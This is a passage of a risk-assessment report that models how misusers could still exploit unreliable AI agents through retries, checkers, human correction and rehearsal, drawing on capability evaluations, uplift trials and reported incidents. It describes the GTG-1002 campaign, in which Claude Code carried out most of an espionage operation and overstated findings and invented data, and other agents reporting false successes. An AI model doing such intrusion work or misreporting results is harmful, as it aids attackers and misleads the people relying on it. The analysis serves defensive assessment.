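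The budget with the highest success rate may therefore use more tokens per success than a smaller one. To illustrate how much a score could change, AISI mentions a model with 5% success at 2 million tokens and 30% at 50 million. If every run used its full budget, each success would take an average of 40 million tokens with the short runs and 167 million with the long ones. Even if the successful long runs used no tokens, the failed ones would use 117 million per success. A misuser who can restart freely would choose the short runs, unless short runs never complete the task.

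Such tasks exist, and they tend to be long. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, a follow-up from later in 2026, covers 78 cyber tasks and 211 software tasks. It finds that the smallest number of tokens any agent needed for a task rises roughly in proportion to the time a skilled person would take, though with wide variation. A task that takes a person an hour takes an agent millions of tokens, and one that takes a week takes billions. No model completed The Last Ones, a 32-step cyber range that would take an expert about 20 hours, with a budget below 30 million tokens, so repeated runs of 10 million tokens would not have completed it, however many there were.

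A tight token limit can make a capable agent look systematically unable to do a task. When AISI raised the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens, the length of cyber task that the best models completed 80% of the time rose from about 2 hours to 14 hours. An assessor should count repeated failures as protection only if the runs were as long as a misuser could afford.

### One long run or several short ones

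*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, June 2026) is the largest comparison of these approaches. It tested six models on five benchmarks. The models were three generations of Anthropic's Opus (4, 4.5 and 4.6) and three of OpenAI's GPT-5 series (5, 5.2 and 5.4). The benchmarks were TerminalBench (86 command-line tasks), SWE-Bench Pro (100 software repairs), FrontierMath (12 advanced mathematics problems), HealthBench (100 difficult medical conversations) and Humanity's Last Exam (100 expert questions). The paper also reused AISI's results for ten models on 71 capture-the-flag tasks and for five models on The Last Ones.

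In the main experiment, each model attempted each task ten times, with 5 to 30 million tokens per run. The model could submit an answer, reconsider and submit another, up to 999 times. In five of the runs it learned only that its answer had been saved. In the other five it learned whether the answer was correct (or, for HealthBench, how many points it had earned), and a fully correct answer ended the run. If a model kept rewording the same answer, the software stopped it.

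In the table, the gain from resubmitting is the difference, in percentage points, between a model's first answer and its best result in the same run. The last two columns compare one long run with ten short runs that use the same total number of tokens. The ten short runs count as a success if at least one of them succeeds.

| Benchmark | Gain from resubmitting without feedback | Gain from resubmitting with feedback | One long run | Ten short runs |
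|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 5.3 | 7.5 | 62.5% | 65.3% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 9.3 | 25.2 | 41.7% | 60.6% |
| HealthBench | 12.7 | 15.7 | 50.1% | 78.4% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 12.7 | 16.0 | 67.3% | 70.1% |
| TerminalBench | 8.4 | 12.4 | 65.7% | 72.0% |

Feedback on whether an answer was right made the most difference on Humanity's Last Exam, where a model can try one short answer after another. The effect on eventual success was statistically significant on that benchmark and on SWE-Bench Pro, but not on the other three benchmarks.

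Splitting the budget helped a lot on the two question-and-answer benchmarks, but much less on the three where the agent uses tools in a persistent environment. On those three, ten short runs beat one long run only near the maximum total budget, such as 23 to 30 million tokens on SWE-Bench Pro. With smaller budgets, each short run ended before the agent had got far enough. Newer models also gained less from splitting. On FrontierMath, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 all did worse with ten short runs than with a single long run, though this comparison used only 12 problems and is weak evidence.

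This suggests that the cheapest plan for a long attack is a few long runs rather than many truncated ones. The comparison holds the total budget fixed, so it doesn't show that restarts are useless for tasks with tools. A misuser who can afford ten full-length runs doesn't have to choose between more runs and longer ones.

Larger token budgets also raised scores far more on some benchmarks than on others. Going from the usual published budget to the largest one tested added about 12 percentage points on FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam, 1.3 on TerminalBench and 0.3 on SWE-Bench Pro. On SWE-Bench Pro with feedback, 31% of runs ended because the model was repeating itself, and only 0.3% because it had run out of tokens. A larger budget would have produced more of the same answer in the repeating runs. On the capture-the-flag tasks, by contrast, all ten models were still improving at 50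 million tokens, so their scores are lower bounds.

McFadyen and colleagues also compared older and newer models. They defined *reach* as the share of tasks that a model solves in at least two runs, and *reliability* as the share of runs that succeed on the tasks within its reach. For a capture-the-flag task of average difficulty, reach rose by about 49 percentage points from the oldest model to the newest, and reliability rose by about 22. Reach improved on all six benchmarks in this analysis and reliability on all but HealthBench, while tokens per solved task fell on only four.

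A gain in reliability makes a task the model can already do cheaper for a misuser, and doubling the success rate p halves the cost per success. A gain in reach can let a misuser buy something that was previously unavailable at any price. The measurements separate the two only approximately. A model that solves a task in 20% of its runs has only a 26% chance of solving it at least twice in five runs, so some of the apparent gains in reach were probably gains in reliability on tasks that older models could already solve occasionally.

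### Recognising a success

In the tests without feedback, McFadyen and colleagues counted a run as a success if any of its answers was right. But the model was not told which answer was right, and a real user would have had to choose one. When the researchers scored only the first or the last answer, success rates fell on most benchmarks. On HealthBench, models often gave a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one.

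To benefit from retries, a misuser needs a checker, which is a way for the user or the agent to tell that a run has succeeded. It may be an automatic test, a visible result or a person with enough expertise. If a checker rejects good results, it only raises the cost per success, which doubles when half of all successes are missed. Accepting failures is a more serious error because it limits what retries can achieve, however much the misuser spends.

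Suppose that a checker accepts every successful run and also a share f of the failed ones. Out of many runs, a share p are successes that it accepts, and a share (1 − p)f are failures that it accepts. The chance that an accepted result is right is therefore

p/(p + (1 − p)f)

| Success rate of a run | f = 0.1% | f = 1% | f = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 99.8% | 98% | 81% |
| 5% | 98% | 84% | 34% |
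| 1% | 91% | 50% | 9% |

A checker that wrongly accepts one failure in ten is tolerable for an agent that succeeds 30% of the time, but nearly useless for one that succeeds 1% of the time. A less reliable agent needs a better checker, so unreliability protects best against harms where a successful attempt is hard to recognise.

Additional runs do not raise this ceiling. Iyengar gives the formula for a user who makes N tries and takes one of the accepted results at random. If s = p + (1 − p)f is the share of all runs that the checker accepts, the chance of ending up with a correct result is

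(p/s) × (1 − (1 − s)^N)

Suppose an agent succeeds on 5% of tries (p = 5%), its checker wrongly accepts 10% of failures (f = 10%), and it retries until the checker accepts a result. Its chance of ending with a correct result is 27% after ten tries and never rises above about 34%. With a perfect checker, that chance would be 40% after ten tries and 95% after 59.

A poor checker is still useful to someone who also has a better but more expensive one. Without the cheap checker, a misuser with this agent would have to run 20 results through the expensive checker for each one that worked. Screening with the cheap checker first reduces that to about three. The 34% ceiling therefore applies only to a misuser who has to act on the first result that passes the cheap checker.

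The limit first drew wide attention as an objection to the hope that weak models could match strong ones through repeated tries. In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) used two sets of short programming exercises whose automatic tests miss some errors. They let models available at the time try until a program passed, then ran more thorough tests. Many programs from weaker models passed the first tests but failed the second. Some of these models could not have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o even with unlimited tries. When the researchers assigned a penalty to wrong programs, the best number of tries was often below ten, and for some weak models it was zero.

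Iyengar, who builds on that work, confirmed that a checker's error rate depends on the agent. On one of the same sets of exercises, the tests accepted 1.5% of the wrong programs by Vicuna-7B, a weak model, and 31% of those by GPT-4o. This is consistent with the finding that weak models produce more false successes, which concerns the share of accepted programs that are wrong. If a model is right 10% of the time and the tests accept 1.5% of its failures, 88% of its accepted programs are right. If it is right 90% of the time and they accept 31% of its failures, the figure is 97%. The better model has the higher figure because it makes far fewer mistakes, even though the tests miss a larger share of them. An assessor therefore has to measure f again when the agent changes.

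A misuser also can't always make up for a weak checker by using several. Iyengar examined 11,015 wrong answers to mathematics problems, each judged by eight AI models. A third of the answers were judged correct by at least six of the eight. Using the majority of nine judgements instead of one changed the final success rate by less than half a percentage point. On difficult science questions, where the judges' errors overlapped less, it raised the rate by as much as 4.8 points.

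Some checkers accept so few wrong answers that their errors can be ignored. The AI judge that graded Humanity's Last Exam for McFadyen and colleagues accepted one of 2,186 wrong answers, or 0.05%. If its errors were independent, it would have a 0.5% chance of accepting at least one of ten failed runs, compared with 65% for a checker with a false-acceptance rate of f = 10%.

### Checkers in cybersecurity, and retries that learn

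*Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (Wei, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) argues that attackers usually have an excellent way to check whether an attempt worked, because an intruder can see whether they have gained access. The researchers tested how much a misuser could improve an agent with a small budget and no outside help. Their model, Qwen2.5-32B-Coder-Instruct, was weak by current standards, and the 36 test tasks came from a hacking competition for high-school students. The agent began with a 58% success rate on a single run. The researchers raised its performance by more than 40% relative to that baseline using eight hours on an advanced AI chip, which cost less than $36.

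More runs and longer runs both helped, with diminishing returns, and in the longer runs the agent often repeated the same command without making progress. The most cost-effective method was to have the model revise its own instructions after each failure before it tried again. The formula for pass@k assumes that every run is independent and has the same chance of success, but a misuser can learn from failures and improve later runs. A price of c/p may therefore be too high even when the evaluator has measured p correctly. The exact size of the gain is weak evidence about current models, which start from a much higher level and may have less to gain from such methods.

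The claim about checkers also holds better for competitions than for open-ended attacks. Wiz Research and Irregular's *Testing AI Agents on Web Security Challenges* reports tests of three models from 2025 on ten capture-the-flag challenges, each a website with a planted weakness. On three of the sites, models succeeded in 30–60% of runs at about $2 a run, or $3 to $7 per success. Without a hidden string to prove success, the agents reported more false successes and exaggerated minor findings. When the testers pointed them at the whole group of sites without a specific target, the cost per success rose by a factor of 2 to 2.5 but stayed below $10.

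### Where retries stop helping

Retries don't help when p is zero. None of the three models solved the tenth website in any run, because the solution required looking for information outside the site and the agents kept attacking the site directly. Switching to another agent is then a better use of money, but it can also fail. Iyengar counted 26 problems, out of 500 in a widely used software benchmark, that none of 175 agent systems had solved.

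A misuser who can't check an agent's results may have a correct one but be unable to identify it. In a test that Iyengar reports, Llama-3-8B-Instruct produced up to 10,000 answers to each of 128 mathematics problems. At least one answer was right for 98% of the problems, but choosing the most common answer found the right one for only about 43%. A checker that always recognized a right answer would have closed that gap. For some harms, there is no easy way to check a result because the only conclusive test is to use it.

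The third limit is anything a run uses up that costs more than tokens, such as a rare material, laboratory time or access to a particular system. Suppose each run of the 32-step task costs $10 in tokens and $2,000 in materials. A success then costs about $58,500 on average, less than $300 of it for tokens, so cheaper AI would barely change the total. A misuser with materials for only five runs has a 16% chance of succeeding. If each run takes two weeks and only one can proceed at a time, the average wait for a success is more than a year.

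Scarce inputs limit only the runs that need them. Wei and colleagues point out that an attacker with a single chance at a real system can first practise on a copy, where failures use up only computing time. If the copy is faithful, the agent can make most of its random mistakes there. To estimate what such a harm would cost a misuser, an assessor has to separate the steps that can be rehearsed from those that consume something scarce or risk detection, and apply the low price of a retry only to the first group.

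## Allowing for a person who corrects the agent

A misuser who watches a run can keep it going after a mistake by pointing out the error, doing the failed step by hand or suggesting another approach. This *human correction* takes time and sometimes skill, but it can take far less effort than starting again. A test of an agent working alone may therefore underestimate what the same agent can do with a person's help.

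### Noticing, repairing and planning

A person can help an agent by noticing an error, repairing a step or supplying the plan. Each takes a different amount of skill.

The easiest way for a person to help is to notice errors, checking single steps as an automatic test sometimes can. If the failure was a random slip, noticing it may be enough, because the agent can try the step again. Suppose a person watching the hypothetical 32-step task notices every mistake and, without repairing anything, allows the agent one more try at that step. Each step then succeeds with probability 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.99, and the chance of completing the task rises from 3.4% to 72%.

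A person repairs a step by doing it themselves, or by correcting the agent's result, when the agent would probably fail again. They need the skill the agent lacks, but only for that step.

A person who supplies the plan chooses the approach, divides up the work and decides which results are worth pursuing, but may not need to do any single step well. For the one website that no agent solved in Wiz Research and Irregular's tests, a hint to look for information outside the site might have been enough.

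### How much repairs add

Let q be the agent's chance of getting a step right, and h the share of its step failures that the person fixes. The chance that a step ends up right is

q' = q + (1 − q)h

and the chance of completing n such steps is q' multiplied by itself n times. For the 32-step task, with q = 0.9:

| Share of failures fixed (h) | Success at each step | Success at the whole task | Average runs per success |
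|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 3.4% | 29 |
| 0.25 | 92.5% | 8.3% | 12 |
| 0.5 | 95% | 19% | 5 |
| 0.75 | 97.5% | 44% | 2.2 |
| 0.9 | 99% | 72% | 1.4 |

With h = 0.9, the person repairs about three steps in an average completed run, and the agent does the other 29 itself. Repairing less than a tenth of the steps makes success about 21 times as likely.

The share h depends on both noticing and repairing. Someone who notices 70% of failures and can fix 70% of those has an h of only 0.49. The formula also assumes that the person never spoils a step that the agent got right. If the person wrongly "corrects" a share g of the good steps, the formula becomes

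q' = q(1 − g) + (1 − q)h

With h = 0.5 and g = 5%, the chance of completing the task is 4.1%, barely higher than without a helper. Good steps outnumber bad ones nine to one, so even a low rate of mistaken corrections cancels out most of the benefit of the useful ones. A helper with poor judgement may do better not to intervene.

An average value of h can mislead in the same way as an average success rate. If every misuser can fix half of the failures, each has a 19% chance of completing the task. If half of the misusers can fix every failure and the rest can fix none, the first group will always succeed and the second will have a 3.4% chance, which gives an average of 52%. The average h is 0.5 in both cases, so an assessor should estimate h separately for each kind of misuser.

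### A step the agent cannot do

Now suppose the agent can never do one of the 32 steps. Its chance of completing the task is zero, however many times the misuser runs it. Noticing the failure doesn't help, because retrying the step will also fail.

For that step q = 0, so q' = h, and the chance of success is the chance that the person does the step. Someone who can always do it raises the chance of completing the task from zero to 0.9^31, or 3.8%. If the same person also fixes half of the agent's other failures, the chance is 20%. A systematic deficit therefore protects only against people who cannot do the step themselves.

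An evaluator can find out which skills a misuser would have to supply. When the agent repeatedly fails at a step, the evaluator gives it a correct result and lets it continue. If the agent then finishes the task, that step was the only barrier. If it gets stuck again, the evaluator corrects that step too and records the skill it required. The evaluator can then ask how many people who might want to cause the harm have those skills or could recruit someone who does.

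A group can be much more likely than a lone misuser to have the skills needed to correct the agent. Suppose a task has two such steps, each requiring a different skill, and one person in ten has each skill, independently. Only one person in a hundred has both skills, but a group of ten has a 42% chance of having both among its members.

### The GTG-1002 espionage campaign

The largely automated attack that Bengio and colleagues cited is the best-known example of people and an agent dividing up harmful work. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes it to a Chinese state-sponsored group that the company calls GTG-1002. The group used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies. Anthropic detected the campaign in mid-September 2025 and confirmed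 a handful of successful intrusions.

According to Anthropic, the agent did 80–90% of the tactical work on its own, and people contributed 10–20% of the total effort. They chose the targets and then stepped in at a few points to approve the move from exploring a network to attacking it, authorise the use of stolen credentials to go further in, and decide which data to take. In one sequence, the agent worked for 1 to 4 hours and the operator for 2 to 10 minutes. In another, the agent spent 2 to 6 hours extracting data and the operator spent 5 to 20 minutes reviewing the result. If the longer sessions needed the longer reviews, the agent worked for 18 to 30 minutes for each minute of human attention.

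The operators also had to deal with false results, because Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes made data up. It reported credentials that did not work and presented publicly available information as important discoveries. Anthropic wrote that the attackers had to validate every claimed result carefully, and called this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. The false results did not stop this group, which had people able to check them.

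The percentages leave out much of the preparation. In CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*, Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, said that people built the software framework that gave Claude its tasks and connected it to other tools, and that this was the hardest part. He estimated that the campaign would have taken a team of about ten people without Claude. People therefore supplied much of the plan before the agent started. After that, they mostly checked its work and either approved the next stage or sent the work back.

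Security experts disputed how much the case proved. Security researcher Kevin Beaumont objected that Anthropic had published no technical traces that would let outsiders verify the attack, and that the techniques were standard and defenders could already detect them. Klein replied that the company had shared such traces privately with partners. TechRadar's *Experts cast doubt over Anthropic claims that Claude was hijacked* reported that Dan Tentler, founder of the security firm Phobos Group, doubted that attackers could get so much more out of the models than anyone else. Another researcher, Daniel Card, called the announcement a "marketing stunt", according to heise online's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack*.

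Jen Easterly, a former head of the US government's cybersecurity agency, credited Anthropic for the disclosure but wrote on LinkedIn that outsiders didn't know which tasks AI had really accelerated, how often people had intervened or how reliable the agent's output was. An assessor would need this information to estimate q and h. If Anthropic's account is broadly right, the case is good evidence that skilled people can work around an unreliable agent, but it doesn't show how much correction the agent needed.

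False results may also be a smaller obstacle now. In a report for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, Mittelsteadt, Kraprayoon and colleagues (2026) point to programmes that reward people for reporting software flaws. In 2025, AI-written reports of invented flaws flooded these programmes. By 2026, the maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, were receiving more reports of genuine flaws than before AI, though many reports still came from AI.

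### How much the misuser's own skill matters

Cisco Talos, Cisco's threat research group, studied records of AI use that hackers had accidentally left exposed. It concluded in August 2026 that an actor's skill largely determines how much they can get from AI. Unskilled actors produced tools that technically worked but had limited functions, and they could do little to improve them, while skilled actors built highly effective systems. According to Axios's summary, *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026), novices struggled to get beyond creating the tools for an attack.

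The repair model predicts this, since a novice can fix fewer failures. But the evidence is limited, because Talos saw only the records of people who had made a security mistake and judged their skill partly from the same material that showed what they had achieved.

Anthropic studied 832 accounts that it had banned for cyber misuse from March 2025 onwards and found that orchestration, rather than technical skill, now separates high-risk actors from low-risk ones. This is compatible with the previous finding if orchestration is itself a skill. Someone who can divide up an operation, connect the tools and judge the results supplies the plan, and may leave most of the technical steps to the agent. As agents get better at single steps, a misuser's ability to fix failed steps should matter less and the ability to plan should matter more, at least until agents can plan well too.

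*Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) gives a more direct comparison. It describes a randomised trial that the research organisation RAND ran for AISI between September 2025 and January 2026. The 157 participants, grouped by skill, attempted three series of security challenges, each series representing a complete attack. Half could use leading AI models of 2025, and the rest had no AI.

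AI made little measurable difference to whether people completed an attack. Nearly everyone failed at the two harder series of challenges, with or without AI. On the easiest series, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 among technical participants. Among people who finished a challenge, novices were 2.2 times as fast with AI and technical participants 1.4 times as fast, but these differences were not statistically significant. The models' refusals also slowed participants down, so the results reflect the models' safeguards as well as their ability.

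The trial doesn't contradict Talos, even though novices seemed to gain more from AI than skilled people did. Talos described what people achieved with AI, while Aguirre and colleagues measured how much AI added, and a novice can gain more than an expert and still achieve much less. An assessor needs the level of success with AI to judge whether a novice can now complete an attack, and the increase over the level without AI to judge how much risk AI has added.

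Newer agents may need so little help that a novice's skill hardly matters. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) came to that view in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, after comparing agents with human participants.

### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

In biology, a person has to do much of the work by hand, because an AI model can advise but cannot do the physical steps. The person must also recognise when the advice is wrong.

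In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI helps beginners with such work. They randomly assigned 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, to two groups. One group of 76 could use the internet but no AI. The other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the filters that normally block dangerous biological questions switched off.

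Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants had 39 four-hour sessions in a real laboratory. They worked with low-risk materials on five tasks that together resembled parts of the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. They received goals but no instructions, and could try each task as often as they liked. The researchers registered their main measure in advance, and the people who judged the results did not know which group had produced them.

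The main measure was whether participants completed all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%), a difference far from statistically significant. People with AI did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, but none of the five showed a significant difference across all participants.

AI seemed to help people get further even when they did not finish. The researchers divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and for 21 of those steps, a larger share of the AI group completed the step. Among participants who attended nearly all the sessions, those with AI also did significantly better on one task, with 80% succeeding compared with 63% of those without it.

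With only nine completions, the main result is very uncertain. Two more completions in the AI group would have put it ahead of the internet group. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with AI either cutting the success rate by about three quarters or more than doubling it. Before the trial, the researchers expected about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to succeed. At the low rate they found, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

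Hong and colleagues later combined all five tasks in one statistical model and estimated that AI makes success at a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. A modest benefit is therefore more likely than none, and a very large one is unlikely for these people and these AI models. Active Site, which ran the trial, calls this a positive trend in its summary, *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*

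Participants began with models that are now old, such as o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5, and GPT-5 arrived only in the last weeks. Writing for METR (2026), a co-author of the trial called the result a snapshot of mid-2025 and noted that four new leading models had appeared during the trial. He added that such trials may underestimate what AI can do in the real world, because people are slow to learn to use it well. Still, the result surprised most experts, who had expected AI to help more, and some lowered their estimates of the risk.

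### Could novices recognise bad advice?

Hong and colleagues suggest that beginners may not know enough to spot a wrong or incomplete answer, or to ask the right follow-up question. An expert can discard a bad suggestion and use the rest. This would help explain why models that outperform specialists on written biology tests helped the participants so little.

Some of the trial's data fit that explanation. Models often recommended the wrong materials for one task. People with AI submitted their first materials requests sooner than the others, but were no more likely to request the right ones. They also thought less of AI's help in the eighth week than in the second, so they probably noticed that something was wrong. Those who used AI more did no better on the one task where the researchers could test this.

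In November 2026, Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues at the biosecurity organisation SecureBio published *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, a closer analysis of the same task, done with RAND. They focused on a decision that participants could make entirely at a computer, with no manual skill, before the laboratory work began. Of the 60 people in the AI group who got that far, the original analysis had counted 56 as having requested the right materials. However, many had requested several options, only some of which were right.

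Rodriguez and colleagues read the laboratory notebooks to see what people had used in their last attempt. Only 29 of the 60 had a plan that could have worked, and 12 of them succeeded, a rate of 41% compared with 20% for all 60. The other 31 could not have succeeded however skilful their laboratory work was. If all 60 had started with a workable plan and succeeded at the 41% rate, about 25 would have completed the task. This estimate is probably too high, since people who chose a workable plan may also have been better in the laboratory.

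The participants could check their products by sending them for analysis, get the result within a day and try again. But a failed result at the end doesn't show which earlier decision caused it. Many of these novices could tell that they had failed but couldn't fix the mistake, because the mistake was in advice they were unable to judge. In the repair model, their h for that step was low, even though they had eight weeks to raise it.

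Manual skill was not the only barrier in the trial, so better models might have made more difference than if it had been. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that misled participants, and handle badly written questions better. A novice with a newer model would have fewer errors to recognise. The manual work would remain, and 17 of the 29 people with a workable plan failed at it.

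### Trials with newer models

Later evidence comes mostly from work at a computer. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, a review from September 2026, cites a study in which novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet on eight sets of digital biology tasks. The review concludes that AI may help much more with analysis than with physical work, which fits the laboratory trial.

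*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), published in November by the AI developer Reflection, describes a small trial with two newer models. Novices had five hours to write a plan for reconstructing a dangerous virus, using either an early version of Reflection's Beam or another model, Kimi K3. Reflection concluded that neither model gave novices material help, but acknowledged that the sample was small and that an outlier affected the comparison. Nobody tested the plans in a laboratory, so the trial could not show whether participants would have noticed and fixed mistakes while following the plans. Reflection says its laboratory trials, with more capable models, are at an early stage.

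For physical work, the evidence that novices cannot make up for a model's shortcomings comes largely from mid-2025 models. An assessor can use it as a baseline but should not assume that the same novices would fail for the same reasons today.

### Do skilled people need an agent?

One might object that correction matters little, because the people best able to correct an agent have the least need for its help. An expert who can fix any step could do the whole task alone. If so, an agent that only experts can use adds no new danger.

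This is largely true when an expert wants to harm one target once and already has time to do it. It is less true when the damage grows with the number of attacks, because the expert can use the time an agent saves to attack more targets. Mittelsteadt and colleagues note that even well-resourced groups have to be selective, because people can manage only so many intrusions at once. Klein's estimate that GTG-1002 did the work of about ten people also suggests that agents can ease this limit.

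The saving depends on how long the expert spends checking. Suppose that a step takes an expert w minutes to do and v minutes to check. The expert checks every step and redoes the ones that the agent gets wrong. Each step then takes v + (1 − q)w minutes of the expert's time on average, and the expert's output rises by a factor of

w/(v + (1 − q)w)

In The Last Ones, the 20-hour cyber range, a step would take an expert 37.5 minutes on average. If all 32 steps were that long, the agent would multiply the expert's output as follows:

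| Agent's success at each step | Three minutes to check a step | Fifteen minutes to check a step |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.7 | 1.1 |
| 90% | 5.6 | 2.0 |
| 99% | 11.1 | 2.4 |

An agent that fails at one step in ten would almost never complete this task alone, but an expert who can check its work quickly could use it to attack more than five times as many targets. If checking is slow, even a very reliable agent would let the expert attack only twice as many targets, or slightly more.

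Measurements of how much time AI saves skilled people are still rough. Hack The Box, a cybersecurity training company, reports that in one of its competitions AI increased the number of challenges solved by a factor of 3.89 at medium difficulty but only 1.69 among the top 5% of teams. The elite teams that combined AI with human oversight nevertheless finished three to four times as fast. This supports both the objection and the reply, since AI added less to what the best teams could solve but still saved them a lot of time. Aguirre and colleagues found a smaller and statistically uncertain gain in speed for technical participants. In biology, the trial of novices cannot show how much time experts save, and its co-author at METR has called for studies of how much AI helps experts.

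The same deficit can therefore affect two misusers very differently. If the agent can never do one of the 32 steps, a novice who cannot do it either will never complete the task. For an expert who checks each step in three minutes, the same deficit adds about 34 minutes of work per target and reduces the gain in output from 5.6 times to 4.8 times.

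## Finding the steps where a failure is final or noticed

Retries help a misuser only if a failed run leaves them free to try again. A failed run may destroy something the misuser needs, or it may alert somebody who blocks access, suspends an account or calls the police. A *final failure* is one that rules out another try for either reason. An assessor can put irreversible steps and detection into the same formula because both end the attempts.

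### The chance of success when some failures are final

Let p be the chance that a run succeeds, d the share of failed runs that are final, and W the chance that the misuser eventually succeeds. The first run succeeds with probability p. With probability (1 − p)(1 − d) it fails without ending the attempts, and the misuser is back where they started:

W = p + (1 − p)(1 − d)W

Solving for W gives

W = p/(p + (1 − p)d)

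| Success rate of a run (p) | d = 0 | d = 0.01 | d = 0.1 | d = 0.5 | d = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 100% | 99.9% | 99% | 95% | 90% |
| 30% | 100% | 98% | 81% | 46% | 30% |
| 5% | 100% | 84% | 34% | 9.5% | 5% |

An agent that succeeds in 5% of runs will eventually succeed if no failure is final, provided the misuser can pay for enough runs. If half of the failures are final, it will probably never succeed, and the attempts will end after an average of 1.9 runs.

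The formula has the same form as the one for a checker that accepts some failures. A misuser who acts on a false success and cannot try again has also suffered a final failure.

The formula is simpler when written as odds. The odds of eventual success are the odds of success in a single run divided by d. At p = 5%, the odds for one run are 1 to 19. If one failure in ten is final, the odds of eventual success are 10 to 19, which is the 34% in the table. Halving d doubles these odds, and doubling p roughly doubles them when p is small. So if a low-success agent starts to succeed twice as often and the defence notices twice as many failures, the two changes roughly cancel out.

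W never falls below p, even if every failure is final. To keep a misuser's chance of success to 10% when p is 5%, at least 47% of failures must be final. If p is 1%, 9% is enough. If p is above 10%, making every failure final is not enough, and the defence has to make the runs themselves less likely to succeed. Because W cannot fall below p, p should be measured in tests where defenders can interrupt a run that would otherwise have worked.

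### Going through the task step by step

The hypothetical 32-step task, with a 90% chance of success at each step, shows how final failures combine with saved progress. In the table, the agent notices every mistake immediately, and each mistake has the same chance d of being final.

| Share of mistakes that are final (d) | Restart from step one | Progress saved after each step |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% |
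| 0.01 | 78% | 97% |
| 0.1 | 26% | 70% |
| 0.5 | 6.6% | 18% |
| 1 | 3.4% | 3.4% |

Saving progress means the agent makes fewer mistakes along the way, so there are fewer chances to catch it. If every mistake is final, saving progress makes no difference.

Usually only a few steps are dangerous for the misuser, and their position matters. Suppose that a mistake is final at just one of the 32 steps. An agent that has to restart from step one after any other mistake eventually succeeds 90% of the time if the dangerous step is the last one, but only 26% of the time if it is the first, because it has to pass the first step again on every run. If the agent can save its progress, the chance is 90% in both cases. An alarm at the first step is therefore most effective against agents that have to keep starting over.

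To find these steps, an assessor can go through the task and ask four questions about each one:

1. If the agent gets this step wrong, what does the misuser lose that they cannot replace?
2. Who could see the mistake, and how long would they take to understand it and act?
3. Would their response end this run, protect this target or stop the misuser altogether?
4. Could the misuser rehearse the step somewhere else first?

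An alert counts towards d only if somebody receives it, understands it and responds effectively. Defenders might notice 90% of failures, correctly interpret half of those and stop the intruder in 40% of the cases they understand. Then d is 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.4, or 18%, and a company that reported only the 90% would greatly overstate its protection.

### Rehearsal

Wei and colleagues pointed out that an agent can practise on a private copy, where failures have no consequences. Suppose an agent has a 5% chance of success per run on the real target, half of its failures there are final, and it retries until it succeeds or fails for good. It would eventually succeed 9.5% of the time. If the misuser first lets it practise on a copy until it finds a working method, and that method succeeds in 60% of runs on the real target, the chance of eventual success rises to 75%.

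The 60% depends on how closely the copy resembles the target. A misuser can install the same widely used software at home, but probably doesn't know how a particular company has configured it or which activity sets off its alarms. Rehearsal helps most with the random slips and ordinary bugs that a copy can reproduce. It helps least with steps that depend on people, because no one can test in advance whether a particular employee will believe a false story.

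Some systems, such as cloud services, let a user simulate a command before running it, to see whether it would be allowed. In the intrusion at Hugging Face described below, the agents used that option for every destructive command they sent to the company's cloud services, according to Adrien Carreira, one of the employees who investigated it.

### Moving on to another target

Detection may also protect one target but leave the misuser free to attack the next. If the misuser has a 9.5% chance of success against each target, the chance of at least one success among 20 independent targets is 1 − 0.905^20, or about 86%. The chance passes 50% at seven targets.

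The result changes if some detections stop the misuser for good, for instance through an arrest. Let e be the share of lost targets that end the campaign this way. The same formula then applies to whole targets instead of runs, with 9.5% in place of p and e in place of d. However many targets remain, the chance of ever succeeding is 51% if one lost target in ten ends the campaign, and 91% if one in a hundred does. Targets may also not be independent. Defenders who share what they have seen can make the next target harder, while a flaw that works against one company may work against every company with the same software.

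AWS's *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* describes a probable case of such switching. Between 11 January and 18 February 2026, a Russian-speaking actor broke into more than 600 FortiGate firewalls in over 55 countries. Amazon's researchers think the actor was one person or a small group, motivated by money, with low to medium technical skill. The actor used at least two commercial AI services to plan attacks and write tools, and got in through login pages that were open to the internet and protected only by weak passwords. Amazon did not see the actor exploit any flaws in the firewalls themselves.

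When the actor met strong defences, they moved on to targets with weaker ones. Their notes recorded repeated failures where victims had updated their software or closed off services. They concluded that one victim's most important systems were "well-protected". The AI services produced accurate commands, but the actor could not repair a failed attack or find another approach when conditions differed from the plan.

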